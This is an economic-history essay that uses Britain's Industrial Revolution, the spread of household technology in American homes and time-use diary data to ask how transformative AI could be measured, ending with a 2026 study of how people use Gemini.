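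Stagnant wages may even have been a success, because Britain's population grew by 1.13% a year between 1770 and 1820, more than twice the rate that the earlier economy could sustain without wages falling. Crafts estimates from past experience that the extra people would have reduced real wages by about 25%, but real wages rose by 12%. A measure of living standards can therefore stay almost level while a large improvement offsets a large strain, and the measure alone doesn't show the two effects separately.

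### Optimists and pessimists

Historians have argued for generations about whether industrialisation initially made ordinary people better off. Allen and Feinstein are pessimists. Gregory Clark, the leading recent optimist, built a new price index and concluded that workers' incomes grew faster than output per head. The estimates Crafts collected vary widely.

| Estimate for 1780–1840 | Increase |
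|---|---|
| Real earnings (Feinstein) | 12% |
| Real earnings (Allen) | 18% |
| Real earnings (Humphries and Weisdorf) | 35% |
| Real earnings (Clark) | 46.5% |
| Output per worker (Crafts) | 38–39% |

Depending on the series, wages lagged far behind output, roughly kept up with it or overtook it.

Much of the difference between Clark and Feinstein comes from their price indices. In *Pessimism Preserved* (2007), Allen combined what he considered the best components of both and obtained a result much closer to Feinstein's. Clark's wage index also shows a pause in growth, though a milder one.

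Clark also estimates that output per head grew by 29% between 1760 and 1860, less than the 73% Crafts had estimated earlier. Clark added up wages, rents and profits, and he estimated rents from property owned by charities. Allen objects that these were rents on new leases. When prices rose during the Napoleonic Wars, rents on new leases rose before the average rent did, so Clark's figure for income in 1801 is too high and his figure for later growth too low. Several estimates of national income made at the time are also close to the total Clark rejects. Allen has the stronger case, at least on output.

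Jane Humphries raises a different objection in *The Lure of Aggregates and the Pitfalls of the Patriarchal Perspective* (2013). Most wage series cover men and treat a man's pay as if it supported a typical family. But many families had no male earner, and in others the wages of women and children determined whether the family was comfortable or hungry. A man's wage could rise while his family became poorer, for instance if spinning machines took away his wife's paid work at home. Humphries also points out that someone had to shop, cook and clean to turn wages into meals and a habitable home, and wage series don't count that work.

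Earlier, Humphries and Sara Horrell had collected the budgets of working-class households and found that family incomes grew less than men's earnings, which supports the pessimists. But Humphries's later work with Jacob Weisdorf gives one of the more optimistic figures in the table. They used the pay of workers hired by the year. Most other long-run wage series start from a daily wage, so historians have to guess how many days people worked.

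### What witnesses said they were doing

Hans-Joachim Voth estimated working time from court records, in which witnesses to a crime often said when they saw it and what they were doing at the time. In *The Longest Years*, Voth (2001) compares this to a modern survey in which people write down what they are doing whenever a device they carry beeps at random. If half of those who are awake at a random moment are working, the average person works for half of their waking hours.

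Voth estimated working hours from the testimony of male witnesses at London's main criminal court, the Old Bailey, and at courts in the north of England. Crimes don't happen evenly through the day, so he gave more weight to hours with few reports and less to hours with many. In 1760, 41.5% of the witnesses were at work when they saw the crime. His figures imply about 17 waking hours a day, so the average man worked 0.415 × 17 × 365, or about 2,575 hours a year.

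| Year | Witnesses at work | Hours of work per year | Hours per week, averaged over the year | Number of witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 41.5% | 2,576 | 50 | 686 |
| 1800 | 53.6% | 3,328 | 64 | 817 |
| 1830 | 54.1% | 3,356 | 65 | 194 |

The direction of change is much more certain than its size. The 95% confidence interval for the increase between 1760 and 1830 runs from 138 to 1,422 hours. For 1760 to 1800, which has larger samples, it runs from 356 to 1,148. The estimated level of working hours could also be too high if courts preferred witnesses who had been at work, but a constant preference would not affect the trend.

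The increase in yearly working hours came from farming, trade and services, so factories do not seem to explain it. Hours in manufacturing were already long in the mid-eighteenth century, at about 3,600 a year, and had not risen by 1830. These estimates by sector are based on few witnesses, particularly in farming, where no year has more than 35.

Some of the growth in output per worker may have come from longer hours. Output per worker rose by about 25% between 1770 and 1830, according to Crafts, while Voth's central estimate is that hours rose by 30% between 1760 and 1830. If both figures are right, workers probably produced more mainly because they worked longer, and hardly any more per hour. The estimates of hours are too uncertain to establish this, but Allen accepts that some of the productivity growth he reports may reflect harder work. GDP would count the additional output but not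 the lost free time. Voth calculates that once lost leisure is taken into account, consumption per head did not improve between 1760 and 1830.

### The industrious revolution

Daily life may have started to change well before the machines arrived. Wages in north-western Europe grew little in the century or more before industrialisation, yet lists of people's belongings at death included more and more goods, such as clocks, curtains and crockery. In *The Industrial Revolution and the Industrious Revolution* (1994), the historian Jan de Vries argued that households could buy more because they had chosen to work more. In his account, from about the middle of the seventeenth century they gave up leisure and made fewer things for themselves. Men worked more days, and women and children did more paid work, so a family could earn more to spend on goods such as tea, sugar and printed cotton even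 if nobody's daily wage rose.

Some of the evidence fits. Broadberry and colleagues cite Mark Overton's research on belongings at death in five English counties, which found that median wealth doubled in real terms between 1550 and 1750. Broadberry also reports estimates in which extra working days per person added 0.17 percentage points a year to growth between the 1640s and 1690s, the largest contribution in any period from the 1340s to the 1860s. Labour has a weight of 0.4 in that calculation, so working days per person must have risen by about 0.4% a year, or almost a quarter over fifty years.

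Other historians doubt that people worked more, or that they did so to buy more goods. Gregory Clark and Ysbrand van der Werf challenged the idea of an industrious revolution, and Voth notes that they found relatively long hours in agriculture. If farm workers already worked a full year, they had little spare time to give up. The increase in hours that Voth himself found came only between 1760 and 1800, when industrialisation had already begun.

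In 2011, Allen and Weisdorf tested whether people worked more because of hardship or to buy new goods. They calculated how many days a labourer had to work to buy a fixed basket of basic goods and compared this with estimates of how many days people worked. Farm labourers worked more when their wages bought less, which suggests that hardship drove them. London workers came to work more days than they needed to buy the basics, so they could have been earning money for new goods.

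The objections weaken de Vries's explanation more than his chronology. Whether families worked longer to buy tea or to afford bread, a record of their time and purchases could have shown a change while growth in output per head was still low. But technology might not have caused that change. A forecaster who sees people working longer or buying different things today has the same difficulty identifying the cause.

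### Heights and death rates

Adult height reflects childhood diet and illness, so historians use it to measure health without relying on prices. Roderick Floud, Kenneth Wachter and Annabel Gregory collected the heights of army and marine recruits for *Height, Health and History* (1990). They found that average height increased among men born in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, then fell among those born towards the middle of the nineteenth. John Komlos analysed similar records and concluded that heights had begun to fall in the eighteenth century.

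The disagreement arises partly because the army turned away short men and changed its minimum height when it needed more soldiers, so historians have to estimate how many short men are missing from the records. Recruits were also volunteers, and if better civilian jobs attract tall, healthy men away from the army, recruits get shorter even when the population does not. Heights give some support to the pessimists for the 1830s and 1840s, but they are inconclusive for earlier decades.

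Death rates provide firmer evidence, especially after civil registration began in 1837. E. A. Wrigley and Roger Schofield used parish records of baptisms and burials to estimate that life expectancy at birth in England rose from about 36 years in 1800 to about 40 in the 1820s. It then hardly changed for several decades, even though output per head grew faster than before.

Conditions in the new industrial cities were much worse. In 1842 the reformer Edwin Chadwick reported that the average age at death among labourers' families was 17 in Manchester and 38 in rural Rutland. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because a fast-growing city has many young children and few old people. Using better methods, Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated in 1998 that life expectancy in large provincial cities fell from about 35 years in the 1820s to about 30 in the following two decades, and did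 not clearly exceed its earlier level until the 1870s. The estimate for the 1820s relies on records from only a few places.

National averages partly concealed this, and they were also held down as more people moved to cities. If life expectancy is 30 in cities and 42 in the countryside, and the urban share rises from 20% to 40%, the national average falls from 39.6 to 37.2 years even though no place has become less healthy. In England, the share of people living in towns of at least 10,000 rose from 13% in 1700 to 43% in 1870, according to figures cited by Broadberry and colleagues.

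### The order in which things changed

Work moved out of the home at yet another time. Handloom weavers, who mostly worked at home, at first benefited from industrialisation because spinning machines supplied them with cheap yarn. Their number grew from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820, according to Crafts. Power looms in factories then replaced them, and by 1850 only 43,000 were left. Their weekly pay rose from 75 old pence in 1770 to 276 in 1805, then fell back to 75 by 1830. Average wages did not rise or collapse comparably, because textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13% of workers even in 1851.

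The shift from farming to industry, by contrast, was well advanced before the Industrial Revolution. According to Broadberry, agriculture employed 58% of English workers in 1522 and 39% by 1700. When he later revised his growth estimates, Crafts also accepted that industry was considerably larger in the mid-eighteenth century than he had assumed.

| Aspect of life | Main period of change | What happened |
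|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 1522–1700, then 1801–1841 | Agriculture's share of workers fell from 58% to 39%, then from 32% to 24% |
| Household belongings | 1550–1750 | Median wealth at death doubled in five counties |
| Working hours | 1760–1800 | The working year grew by about 750 hours, with a wide margin of error |
| Total output | From the 1780s | Growth rose from 0.8% to 1.5% a year, then to 2.4% after 1830 |
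| Place of work in weaving | 1820–1850 | More than four-fifths of handloom weavers disappeared |
| Output per head | After 1830 | Growth rose above 1% a year |
| Real wages | After 1830 | Growth rose from 0.15% to about 1% a year |
| Health in large cities | 1830s–1870s | Life expectancy fell and took decades to recover |

By 1830, men in Britain were probably working hundreds of hours more each year than their grandfathers had, factories were putting weavers out of work, and European states had conquered large parts of the Americas and Asia. Someone relying on a single indicator, such as output or wages, could still easily have concluded that little was happening. Output per head had grown by only 0.25% a year since 1801, and real wages were 14% higher than in 1770. Britain's Industrial Revolution would never have met a threshold of 20% growth.

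Measures of daily life would also have been unreliable on their own. Working hours rose early but levelled off after 1800, just before the power loom spread. Occupations had been changing for centuries, so a shift out of farming would have been weak evidence of anything new. Life expectancy in the large cities fell while output grew. An observer who expected a transformation to make people healthier would have taken the 1830s and 1840s as evidence against one. A test for transformative AI should therefore count large changes for the worse as well as for the better.

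## Growth and daily life in American homes since 1870

American homes changed most about a century after Britain's first factories opened, and official surveys recorded the later part of that change. In his 2016 book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, Northwestern University economist Robert Gordon argues that daily life changed far more between 1870 and 1970 than in the decades since, and that GDP greatly understates the earlier change.

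### The special century

In 1870, working-class Americans carried their bathwater in from outside and warmed it over an open hearth. The average housewife in North Carolina walked 148 miles a year carrying 35 tons of water, according to an 1880s survey cited in *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (Gordon, 2012).

Gordon credits the transformation to a cluster of "Great Inventions" from the late nineteenth century, chiefly electricity, the internal combustion engine and running water. These made many others possible, from lifts and refrigerators to suburbs and supermarkets. He also stresses that many of the changes could happen only once. Trains between cities averaged about 25 miles an hour in 1870, and the Boeing 707 flew at 550 in 1958. Ordinary airliners have flown no faster since, and the supersonic Concorde went out of service in 2003.

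After 1970, progress was rapid only in entertainment, communication and information technology, according to Gordon's *The end of economic growth* (2016), an extract from the book. Americans spent about 7% of GDP on these in 2014. Food, clothing, housing and transport changed much more slowly, and Gordon thinks the microwave oven is the only new kitchen appliance since 1970 with a significant impact. His argument is therefore partly about what Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call breadth.

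### When homes got water, power and machines

The first housing census was in 1940, so earlier figures are less certain. *Engines of Liberation* (Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu, 2005) reports that 24% of houses had running water in 1890. Around 1900, only 3% of homes had electric light, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, gives Gordon's national figures for light, water and toilets in 1940.

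The later figures for plumbing, cars and telephones come from the census, mostly from *Housing Units* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2003). The U.S. Census Bureau's *Historical Census of Housing Tables* define "complete plumbing" as hot and cold piped water, a bath or shower, and a flush toilet. The table's figures for appliances in the 1920s come from the World Economic Forum's *Why household appliances are the 20th century's most disruptive technologies* (2015). The 1950s figure for washing machines is the weakest, because it comes from *Farmstead Economics*, a personal blog post about Gordon's book.

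| Technology | Before 1940 | 1940 | After 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running water | 24% of homes in 1890 | 70% | – |
| Electric light | 3% around 1900, half in the 1920s | 80% | – |
| Indoor flush toilet | – | 60% | 71% in 1950 |
| Complete plumbing | – | 55% | 83% in 1960, 93% in 1970, 99% in 1990 |
| Refrigerator | Under a third in the 1920s | 56% of urban homes | – |
| Washing machine | About a third in the 1920s | – | About 75% in the late 1950s |
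| Car | 89 vehicles per 100 households in 1930 | – | 79% in 1960, 90% in 2000 |
| Telephone | – | – | 79% in 1960, 98% in 2000 |

The table's apparent fall in car ownership between 1930 and 1960 comes from a change in measure. The 1930 figure is the number of registered motor vehicles divided by the number of households, so it includes trucks and second cars. The later figures give the share of households with at least one car. The number of vehicles in the country grew from 8,000 in 1900 to 26.8 million in 1930.

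National averages also combine very different places. In 1940, 94% of urban homes had water and sewer pipes, but about 80% of homes in Mississippi had no flush toilet, according to the Census Bureau. Places also adopted new technologies in different orders. Gordon reports that 93% of Iowa farmers owned a car by 1926, so many farm families probably had a car years before an indoor toilet.

### Growth over the same decades

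Gordon's 2012 paper puts GDP per person, in 2005 prices, at about $6,350 in 1906, $8,000 in 1929, $16,000 in 1957, $32,000 in 1988 and $44,800 in 2007. These levels imply the growth rates below.

| Period | Growth in GDP per person per year | Changes in home life |
|---|---|---|
| 1906–1929 | 1.0% | Electric light, cars and plumbing spread through the cities |
| 1929–1957 | 2.5% | Refrigerators and washing machines became common, and plumbing spread to small towns and farms |
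| 1957–1988 | 2.3% | Air conditioning and second cars spread, and many married women took paid jobs |
| 1988–2007 | 1.8% | The internet and mobile phones spread |

Growth was slowest while city homes were changing most. Gordon calls this a puzzle and suspects errors in the statistics. One likely source of error is the consumer price index, which left out car prices until 1936, as Gordon (2016) notes in *Perspectives on The Rise and Fall of American Growth*. Improvements in cars before then probably went unrecorded. Coyle and Poquiz expect a similar delay with AI, because statistical offices will need time to update their categories and methods.

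Other gains would have been missing even from perfect GDP figures. A family that no longer had to haul water gained time and comfort, but GDP didn't count this because the hauling had been unpaid. Infant mortality fell from 22% in 1890 to less than 1% after 1950, partly because clean water prevented disease. Crafts (2016), in a paper also called *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, converted falling death rates into an equivalent gain in income. According to Gordon, including this gain triples the growth rate for both 1900–1929 and 1929–1950.

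From 1929, economic growth and changes in home life tracked each other more closely for a time. GDP per person doubled in 28 years, while millions of homes got plumbing and appliances. It doubled again in the next 31 years, but there was much less left to change in a home's basic equipment. The share of homes with complete plumbing rose by 28.5 percentage points from 1940 to 1960, 14.1 points from 1960 to 1980, and 1.5 points from 1980 to 2000.

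The growth figures support Gordon's claim of a slowdown after 1970. Output per hour of work grew by 1.50% a year from 1890 to 1920, by 2.82% from 1920 to 1970 and by 1.62% from 1970 to 2014. Total factor productivity, which he considers the best available guide to innovation, grew almost three times as fast in the middle period as in the other two. GDP therefore reflected the changes in daily life from 1920 to 1970 much better than those from 1870 to 1920.

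### Why electricity took so long to change factories

Thomas Edison opened his power station on Pearl Street in Manhattan in 1882, but electricity had little effect on factory productivity for almost four decades. The economic historian Paul David attributed the delay to how factories used power. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) found that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929.

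In a steam-powered factory, a central engine turned long shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Owners at first added electric motors to this arrangement. In the "group drive" system, each motor turned a section of shafting that drove several machines. This saved some energy but left the factory largely unchanged.

The large gains came from "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor. Factories no longer needed heavy overhead shafts, so they could occupy lighter, single-storey buildings. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, which moved materials through the plant faster, and could alter one department without shutting down the rest. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, concluded that higher output from the same labour and capital mattered more than the energy saved.

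Rebuilding a factory this way was expensive, and replacing an old steam- or water-powered plant that still worked was rarely profitable. Electricity from large regional power stations also didn't become much cheaper until after about 1914. During the 1920s, businesses invested heavily in new plants, and electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% to nearly 80%.

Higher wages contributed to the surge in productivity, alongside cheap power and new buildings. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50–70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. This gave employers more reason to use labour efficiently and keep experienced workers. David and Wright think the surge came from the combination of expensive labour and electricity. They note that productivity growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main branches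 of manufacturing, which suggests common causes rather than a few lucky inventions.

About half of American homes had electric light in the 1920s, and factories had reached a similar level of electrification by 1919. But a household benefited from electric light on the first evening, without rebuilding the house, whereas a factory owner might wait twenty years for the full benefit of a motor. The immediate benefits to households are easy to miss in productivity figures, and David's *Computer and Dynamo* argues that the dynamo's early effects were hard to capture in them.

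Running water reached most urban homes earlier than electricity did. The number of municipal waterworks grew tenfold between 1870 and 1900, and most urban homes got running water and indoor plumbing between 1890 and 1930. Someone studying city homes in 1910 could have seen a large change under way a decade before factory productivity began to rise quickly, but they would have seen much less of it if they had looked only at electricity.

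### The washing machine and the internet

The economist Ha-Joon Chang claimed in *23 Things They Don't Tell You About Capitalism* (2010) that the washing machine has changed the world more than the internet. His main reason, according to Prospect's *Capitalism in question* (2010), is that household appliances freed women from time-consuming chores. He also thought the internet unimpressive compared with the telegraph, which had already made transatlantic messages far faster. He told the NZ Herald that people tend to play down the effects of older technologies.

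The Adam Smith Institute's *23 Things We're Telling You About Capitalism IV*, a free-market critique, largely agrees that household technology has "so far at least" had more effect than the internet, provided the washing machine stands for labour-saving devices in general. It rejects the comparison between the internet and the telegraph, since an email can reach 5,000 people at once and carry files.

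The best-known measurement of time saved on laundry comes from a study of 12 farm wives in 1945–46, which Greenwood and colleagues describe. One of them, Mrs Verett, needed about 4 hours to wash a 38-pound load by hand and 4.5 hours to iron it. With electrical equipment she needed 41 minutes and 1.75 hours, a saving of about six hours. But her old method already included a gas-powered washing machine. The new equipment was an electric washer, a dryer, an electric iron and a water system with a heater. The study shows how much time all these improvements together could save one woman, but gives no separate figure for the washing machine.

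Greenwood and colleagues then asked whether such devices could explain why so many married women took paid jobs in the twentieth century. In their model, appliance prices keep falling, and each couple decides when to buy and whether the wife should work outside the home. Richer couples buy first. Women's employment rises by 51 percentage points in the model. Appliances alone account for 28 of those points, and the narrowing pay gap between women and men alone accounts for only 10. Most of the remaining rise comes from the two together, because higher pay attracts more women into jobs once housework takes less time.

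The model shows that appliances could have drawn women into paid work, but it assumes that women do all the housework and leaves out changes in social attitudes and in the kinds of jobs available. Ideas for India's *Fruits of liberation* presents Greenwood's argument alongside another, that these changes might have drawn women into work first and families with two incomes might then have bought the machines.

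Coen-Pirani, León and Lugauer (2010), in *The effect of household appliances on female labor force participation*, tried to determine whether appliances led married women to take jobs, rather than the reverse. They predicted whether a married woman owned an appliance from how common it was among single women in her state. Single women's employment did not rise in the 1960s, so it could not have caused the spread of appliances. The results suggested that appliances helped married women into work, and an earlier version of the study attributed about a third of the decade's increase in their employment to appliances. Cavalcanti and Tavares, in *Assessing the Engines of Liberation*, found a smaller effect in Britain, where cheaper appliances explained 10–15% of the rise between 1975 and 1999.

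Chang's claim is therefore plausible for household technology as a whole, at least up to 2010, although scholars disagree about how much time appliances saved. The comparison also favours the older technology, because by 2010 Americans had been buying electric washing machines for about ninety years, while the web had been in wide use for only about fifteen.

### How women's jobs raised measured growth

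GDP per person equals output per hour multiplied by paid hours per person. If output per hour grows by 1.4% a year and paid hours per person by 0.5%, GDP per person grows by about 1.9%. Gordon writes that the movement of women into jobs between 1965 and 1990 made GDP per person grow faster than output per hour. Coyle (2026), in *Unpaid Work in the AI Age*, says this shift partly explains the rise in British and American growth figures in the 1970s and 1980s.

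The washing machine thus affected GDP in two stages, decades apart. At first it shortened unpaid housework, which GDP excludes, so only the purchase of the machine appeared in the figures and growth understated the change in the home. Later, some of the women who spent less time on chores took paid jobs. GDP included everything they produced at work without subtracting the housework they no longer did, so growth overstated the change in the home.

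Gordon says daily life changed more slowly after 1970, but by his own dates much of women's move into paid work happened after that. For a woman who would once have spent her adult life at home, a job changed how she spent her days as much as most of the inventions on his list did, though a survey of household equipment would not have shown that change.

### What Gordon may have undercounted

Gordon's critics can point to gains since 1970 that GDP also leaves out. Coyle notes that people now use digital tools for banking and planning trips, tasks for which they once consulted a professional. That moves work out of GDP and into the home. GDP also omits most of the benefit of free services such as search engines and social media.

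Medicine also kept improving. Life expectancy in the United States rose from 45 years in 1870 to 72 in 1970, or 2.7 years per decade. It then rose more slowly, by roughly 1.7 years per decade, and reached 79 by about 2012, but seven more years of life is still a substantial change.

Gordon agrees that GDP still misses improvements, but argues that it missed more before 1970, because later innovation affected fewer parts of life and statisticians got better at adjusting prices for quality, particularly for cars and computers. Crafts accepts that real living standards grew much faster than GDP per person, though he doubts Gordon's claim that the Second World War set off a leap in productivity. *Tech Slowdown Threatens the American Dream* (2016) reports a finding by the economist John Fernald that digital advances have added too little growth to make up for the lack of broader technological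 progress. This finding answers the objection about productivity better than the one about free services, because productivity figures would not include the value of those services to users.

A more basic problem is choosing what to count. Once nearly every home has a toilet, adoption can't grow much further. Any list of goods from 1900 will therefore show rapid change at first and almost none later, even if new goods keep arriving. A list that began with the personal computer would make the years before 1970 look static. Gordon reduces this problem by comparing broad needs such as food, transport and health, but he still has to judge whether air conditioning changed life more than the mobile phone without a common unit for comparing them.

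Gordon's history of American homes before 1970 is also stronger than his forecast. He expected output per hour to grow by only 1.2% a year from 2015 to 2040. Output per hour outside farming, a slightly narrower measure, has grown almost twice as fast since the end of 2019. The economist Daron Acemoglu complained that the book treats innovation like "manna from heaven", without explaining where it comes from. If Gordon cannot explain why the Great Inventions arrived together, he has little basis for ruling out another cluster.

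### Plumbing or gadgets

In a 2012 paper, Gordon asks readers to choose between two options. The first is to keep running water, indoor toilets and the electronics of 2002, including a laptop that can reach Amazon, but give up everything invented since. The second is to keep every invention up to 2012, including Facebook and the iPad, but carry water in and waste out, and use an outhouse across the yard even at three in the morning on a rainy night.

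When Gordon offered audiences this choice, they usually laughed because the first option was so obviously better. He admits that he never tried it with a group of 15-year-olds.

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, replied on his blog The Technium with an example from a poor part of Yunnan, China. The farmers he visited had no running water, grid electricity or toilets, but they all had solar-charged mobile phones and accounts on Chinese social networks. This is limited evidence of what people value most, because the farmers may have wanted plumbing more and been unable to get it. A family can buy a phone on its own for a modest sum, but running water usually requires pipes, pumps and a supply that the whole village shares.

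Gordon's question shows that enthusiasm for a new product is a poor guide to its importance. People who talked constantly about their phones in 2012 would still have given up a decade of electronics to keep a toilet they never thought about. The attention that AI products attract is likewise a poor guide to how much they matter.

Asking people to choose between plumbing and the electronics introduced from 2002 to 2012 compares ten years of progress with an invention that took more than half a century to reach most homes. A preference for plumbing therefore doesn't show that life was changing faster when plumbing spread. It also doesn't show that computing as a whole matters less, since people who choose plumbing keep the internet and all the computers of 2002. In the 1940s, about one in ten American homes gained complete plumbing. It would be fairer to compare that decade with 2002–2012,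 but it is much harder to say whether a huge improvement for a tenth of households outweighs a smaller one for most of them.

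## Measuring change in how people spend their time

Technologies as different as plumbing and mobile phones can be compared by how much time they save or take up. Everyone has 24 hours a day, so a minute added to one activity has to come from another. Researchers can compare a change in time spent cooking with a change in time spent on paid work without putting a price on either, and they don't need to adjust minutes for inflation. The main weakness of this measure is that it counts an hour of carrying water the same as an hour of choosing a film.

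### How a time diary works

The American Time Use Survey (ATUS) has collected time diaries continuously since 2003. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), an interviewer telephones one person aged 15 or over from each selected household and goes through the previous day in order, from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m. The person reports what they did, how long it took and, for most activities, where they were and who was with them. The answers must add up to 24 hours, which leaves less room for exaggeration than asking how many hours someone works or cleans.

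The bureau assigns each person a day of the week in advance, so nobody can pick an unusually busy or quiet one. It assigns half the sample to weekends, then weights the diaries so that weekends make up two-sevenths of the results. Each person takes part only once.

Coders give every activity a six-digit code with three levels. Cleaning a kitchen comes under household activities (02), then housework (0201), then interior cleaning (020101). The top level has 17 categories. Coders follow detailed rules for borderline cases. For example, making breakfast for a child counts as food preparation, and watching television with a child counts as leisure. The codes describe the activity rather than the tool, so an hour of homework gets the same code whether or not the student uses a chatbot.

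Economists separate unpaid work from leisure using a test that Margaret Reid proposed in 1934. An unpaid activity is household production if the person could in principle pay someone else to do it. Cooking and cleaning pass the test, while sleeping and watching a film fail. *AI, household time, and productivity* (Coyle, Codreanu and Turrell, 2026) suggests that the "someone else" could now be an algorithm. The test works less well for things people do partly for pleasure, such as gardening. It also excludes studying, one of the main uses of AI, because nobody can learn on another person's behalf.

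Published averages include people who did not do the activity that day, so an average can fall because fewer people do the activity or because those who do it spend less time on it. Americans spent an average of 47 minutes a day socialising in 2003 and 35 minutes in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in detailed primary activities* and its 2025 results. Almost the whole decline came from a fall in the share of people who socialised on a given day, from 40% to 30%. Those who did socialise spent about 1.9 hours on it in both years.

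### Comparing two years

The dissimilarity index reduces these changes to one number. If aᵢ is activity i's share of the day in the first year and bᵢ is its share in the second, the index is D = ½ Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|. It is 0 if the shares are the same in both years and 1 if the two days have no activities in common. The formula halves the sum because it counts each minute that moves between activities twice, as a loss for one and a gain for the other.

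| Activity (hours per day) | 2003 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal care, mostly sleep | 9.34 | 9.80 | +0.46 |
| Leisure and sports | 5.11 | 5.16 | +0.05 |
| Paid work and related activities | 3.69 | 3.32 | −0.37 |
| Household activities | 1.83 | 1.99 | +0.16 |
| Eating and drinking | 1.21 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Buying goods and services | 0.81 | 0.69 | −0.12 |
| Caring for household members | 0.56 | 0.49 | −0.07 |
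| Education | 0.47 | 0.44 | −0.03 |
| Organisations, civic duties and religion | 0.32 | 0.28 | −0.04 |
| Caring for people outside the household | 0.28 | 0.15 | −0.13 |
| Telephone calls, mail and email | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Other | 0.19 | 0.27 | +0.08 |

The absolute changes add up to 1.51 hours. Half of that, about 45 minutes, is the time someone would have to reassign to turn the average day in 2003 into the average day in 2025. This is 3.1% of a day, so D = 0.031.

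The result depends on which people are compared and how finely their activities are divided. For men alone, D is 0.041, or 59 minutes, mainly because they did 44 minutes less paid work. For women, it is 0.026, or 38 minutes. Using finer categories can raise the index but never lower it, because they show changes that cancel out within a broad category. For instance, Americans spent 11 more minutes a day preparing food and clearing up, but 3 fewer on housework such as cleaning and laundry.

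Some of the change is probably due to the population aging. In 2025, people aged 65 to 74 worked an average of 1.1 hours a day, compared with 4.7 hours for those aged 45 to 54. A larger share of retired people would lower average working time even if habits at each age stayed the same, so a careful comparison would hold the age mix constant.

Sampling error also raises the index, because any random difference between two samples counts as change. The bureau's *ATUS 1220-0175 Supporting Statement B* (2019) gives the errors for 2017, when the survey had about 10,000 diaries. If those errors are adjusted to the 2025 sample of about 6,100, two years with no real change would still appear to differ by about 12 minutes, a D of 0.008. The average American day has changed by only about 2 minutes a year since 2003. The index is therefore useful for comparing years that are far apart, but almost useless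 for comparing consecutive years.

### The normal pace of change

Coyle, Codreanu and Turrell report that the time spent on most detailed activities changed by around five minutes a day over the two decades before 2024. Leisure computer use, pet care and exercise were among those that increased. The five-minute figure better describes the activities that changed noticeably, since many of the survey's hundreds of detailed activities take up less than a minute of the average day. A few broader activities changed faster. Time spent playing games and using computers for leisure rose from 25 to 37 minutes a day between 2015 and 2025.

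Earlier changes were larger. In *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States* (2009), Valerie Ramey combined many older diary studies and found that American women of prime working age did about 6 hours less household production a week in 1965 than in 1900, and another 12 hours less by 2005. Men's household production rose by 13 hours a week over the whole period. The average for the entire population rose slightly.

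| Group and activity | Period | Change in minutes per day | Average pace per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| British men, paid work (Voth) | 1760–1800 | +124 | 3.1 minutes |
| American women, household production (Ramey) | 1900–1965 | −51 | 0.8 minutes |
| American women, household production (Ramey) | 1965–2005 | −103 | 2.6 minutes |
| American men, household production (Ramey) | 1900–2005 | +111 | 1.1 minutes |
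| American men, paid work (Bureau of Labor Statistics) | 2003–2025 | −44 | 2.0 minutes |

During the Industrial Revolution, British men's working time changed only about one and a half times as fast as American men's has since 2003, although Voth's estimate has a wide margin of error. The pace of change in a single activity is therefore weak evidence of a transformation. The total change was much larger in Britain, at about two hours a day.

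Ramey's figures also raise a problem with using housework as an indicator. Running water, electricity and most major appliances reached American homes before 1965, but women's housework fell more slowly in the decades before that year than in the four after it. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan offered an explanation in *More Work for Mother* (1983). Appliances removed much of the heavy labour, but families came to expect cleaner clothes and more varied meals. Husbands, children and servants had done some of the labour that appliances saved. Housewives also took over tasks that families had once sent out, such as laundry, and drove to shops instead of having goods delivered.

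Total hours of housework would therefore not have shown much of what Gordon considers the greatest change in the history of the American home. More detailed records would have shown that people stopped carrying water and spent more of the week driving children around. AI could similarly change what people do at home without much change in total hours if they used it to plan more ambitious meals or compare more products before buying one.

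Estimates of growth in leisure depend heavily on the starting date and on which activities count as leisure. Mark Aguiar and Erik Hurst found in *Measuring Trends in Leisure* (2007) that men gained roughly 6 to 9 hours of leisure a week between 1965 and 2003, and women 4 to 8 hours. Ramey and Neville Francis found in *A Century of Work and Leisure* (2009) that leisure had risen by only 4 or 5 hours a week since 1900. One researcher may count playing with children as leisure and another as unpaid work, so a forecast about leisure needs to list the activity codes it includes.

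### Google's ATLAS study

Time diaries show how long people spend on an activity but not whether AI helped. The largest attempt to connect the two is *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 14.65 million interactions with Google's Gemini models from 6 to 19 April 2026. The data came from the Gemini app, AI Mode in Google Search, and unpaid use of the interface that lets developers build Gemini into their own software.

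Automated filters first removed personal details. A classifier then separated work from other uses, and Gemini summarised each conversation. Software grouped similar summaries into clusters, discarding any that represented fewer than ten users. Gemini matched the remaining clusters to occupations and work tasks, or to ATUS activities if they were unrelated to work.

To study home use, the team excluded the developer interface, leaving about 10 million conversations. More than 86% of these took place outside paid work. Leisure topics made up 26.4% of all conversations worldwide, education 20.7%, paid work 13.5%, household activities 11% and personal care 9%.

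The team then compared each activity's share of non-work conversations in the United States with its share of Americans' waking time outside work.

| Activity | Share of conversations relative to share of time |
|---|---|
| Government services and civic obligations | Almost 20 times |
| Professional and personal care services | More than 7 times |
| Education | 5.8 times |
| Consumer purchases | Almost 3 times |
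| Leisure; household activities | About equal |
| Eating and drinking | About one-eighteenth |

In the more detailed categories, people consulted Gemini about homework, their own health and comparison shopping disproportionately often for the time they spent on them. Watching television, washing and cleaning made up a much smaller share of conversations than of people's time. Overall, people tended to ask more about activities they spent more time on. Time use explained nearly half of the variation in conversations across the broadest categories and about a fifth across the most detailed ones.

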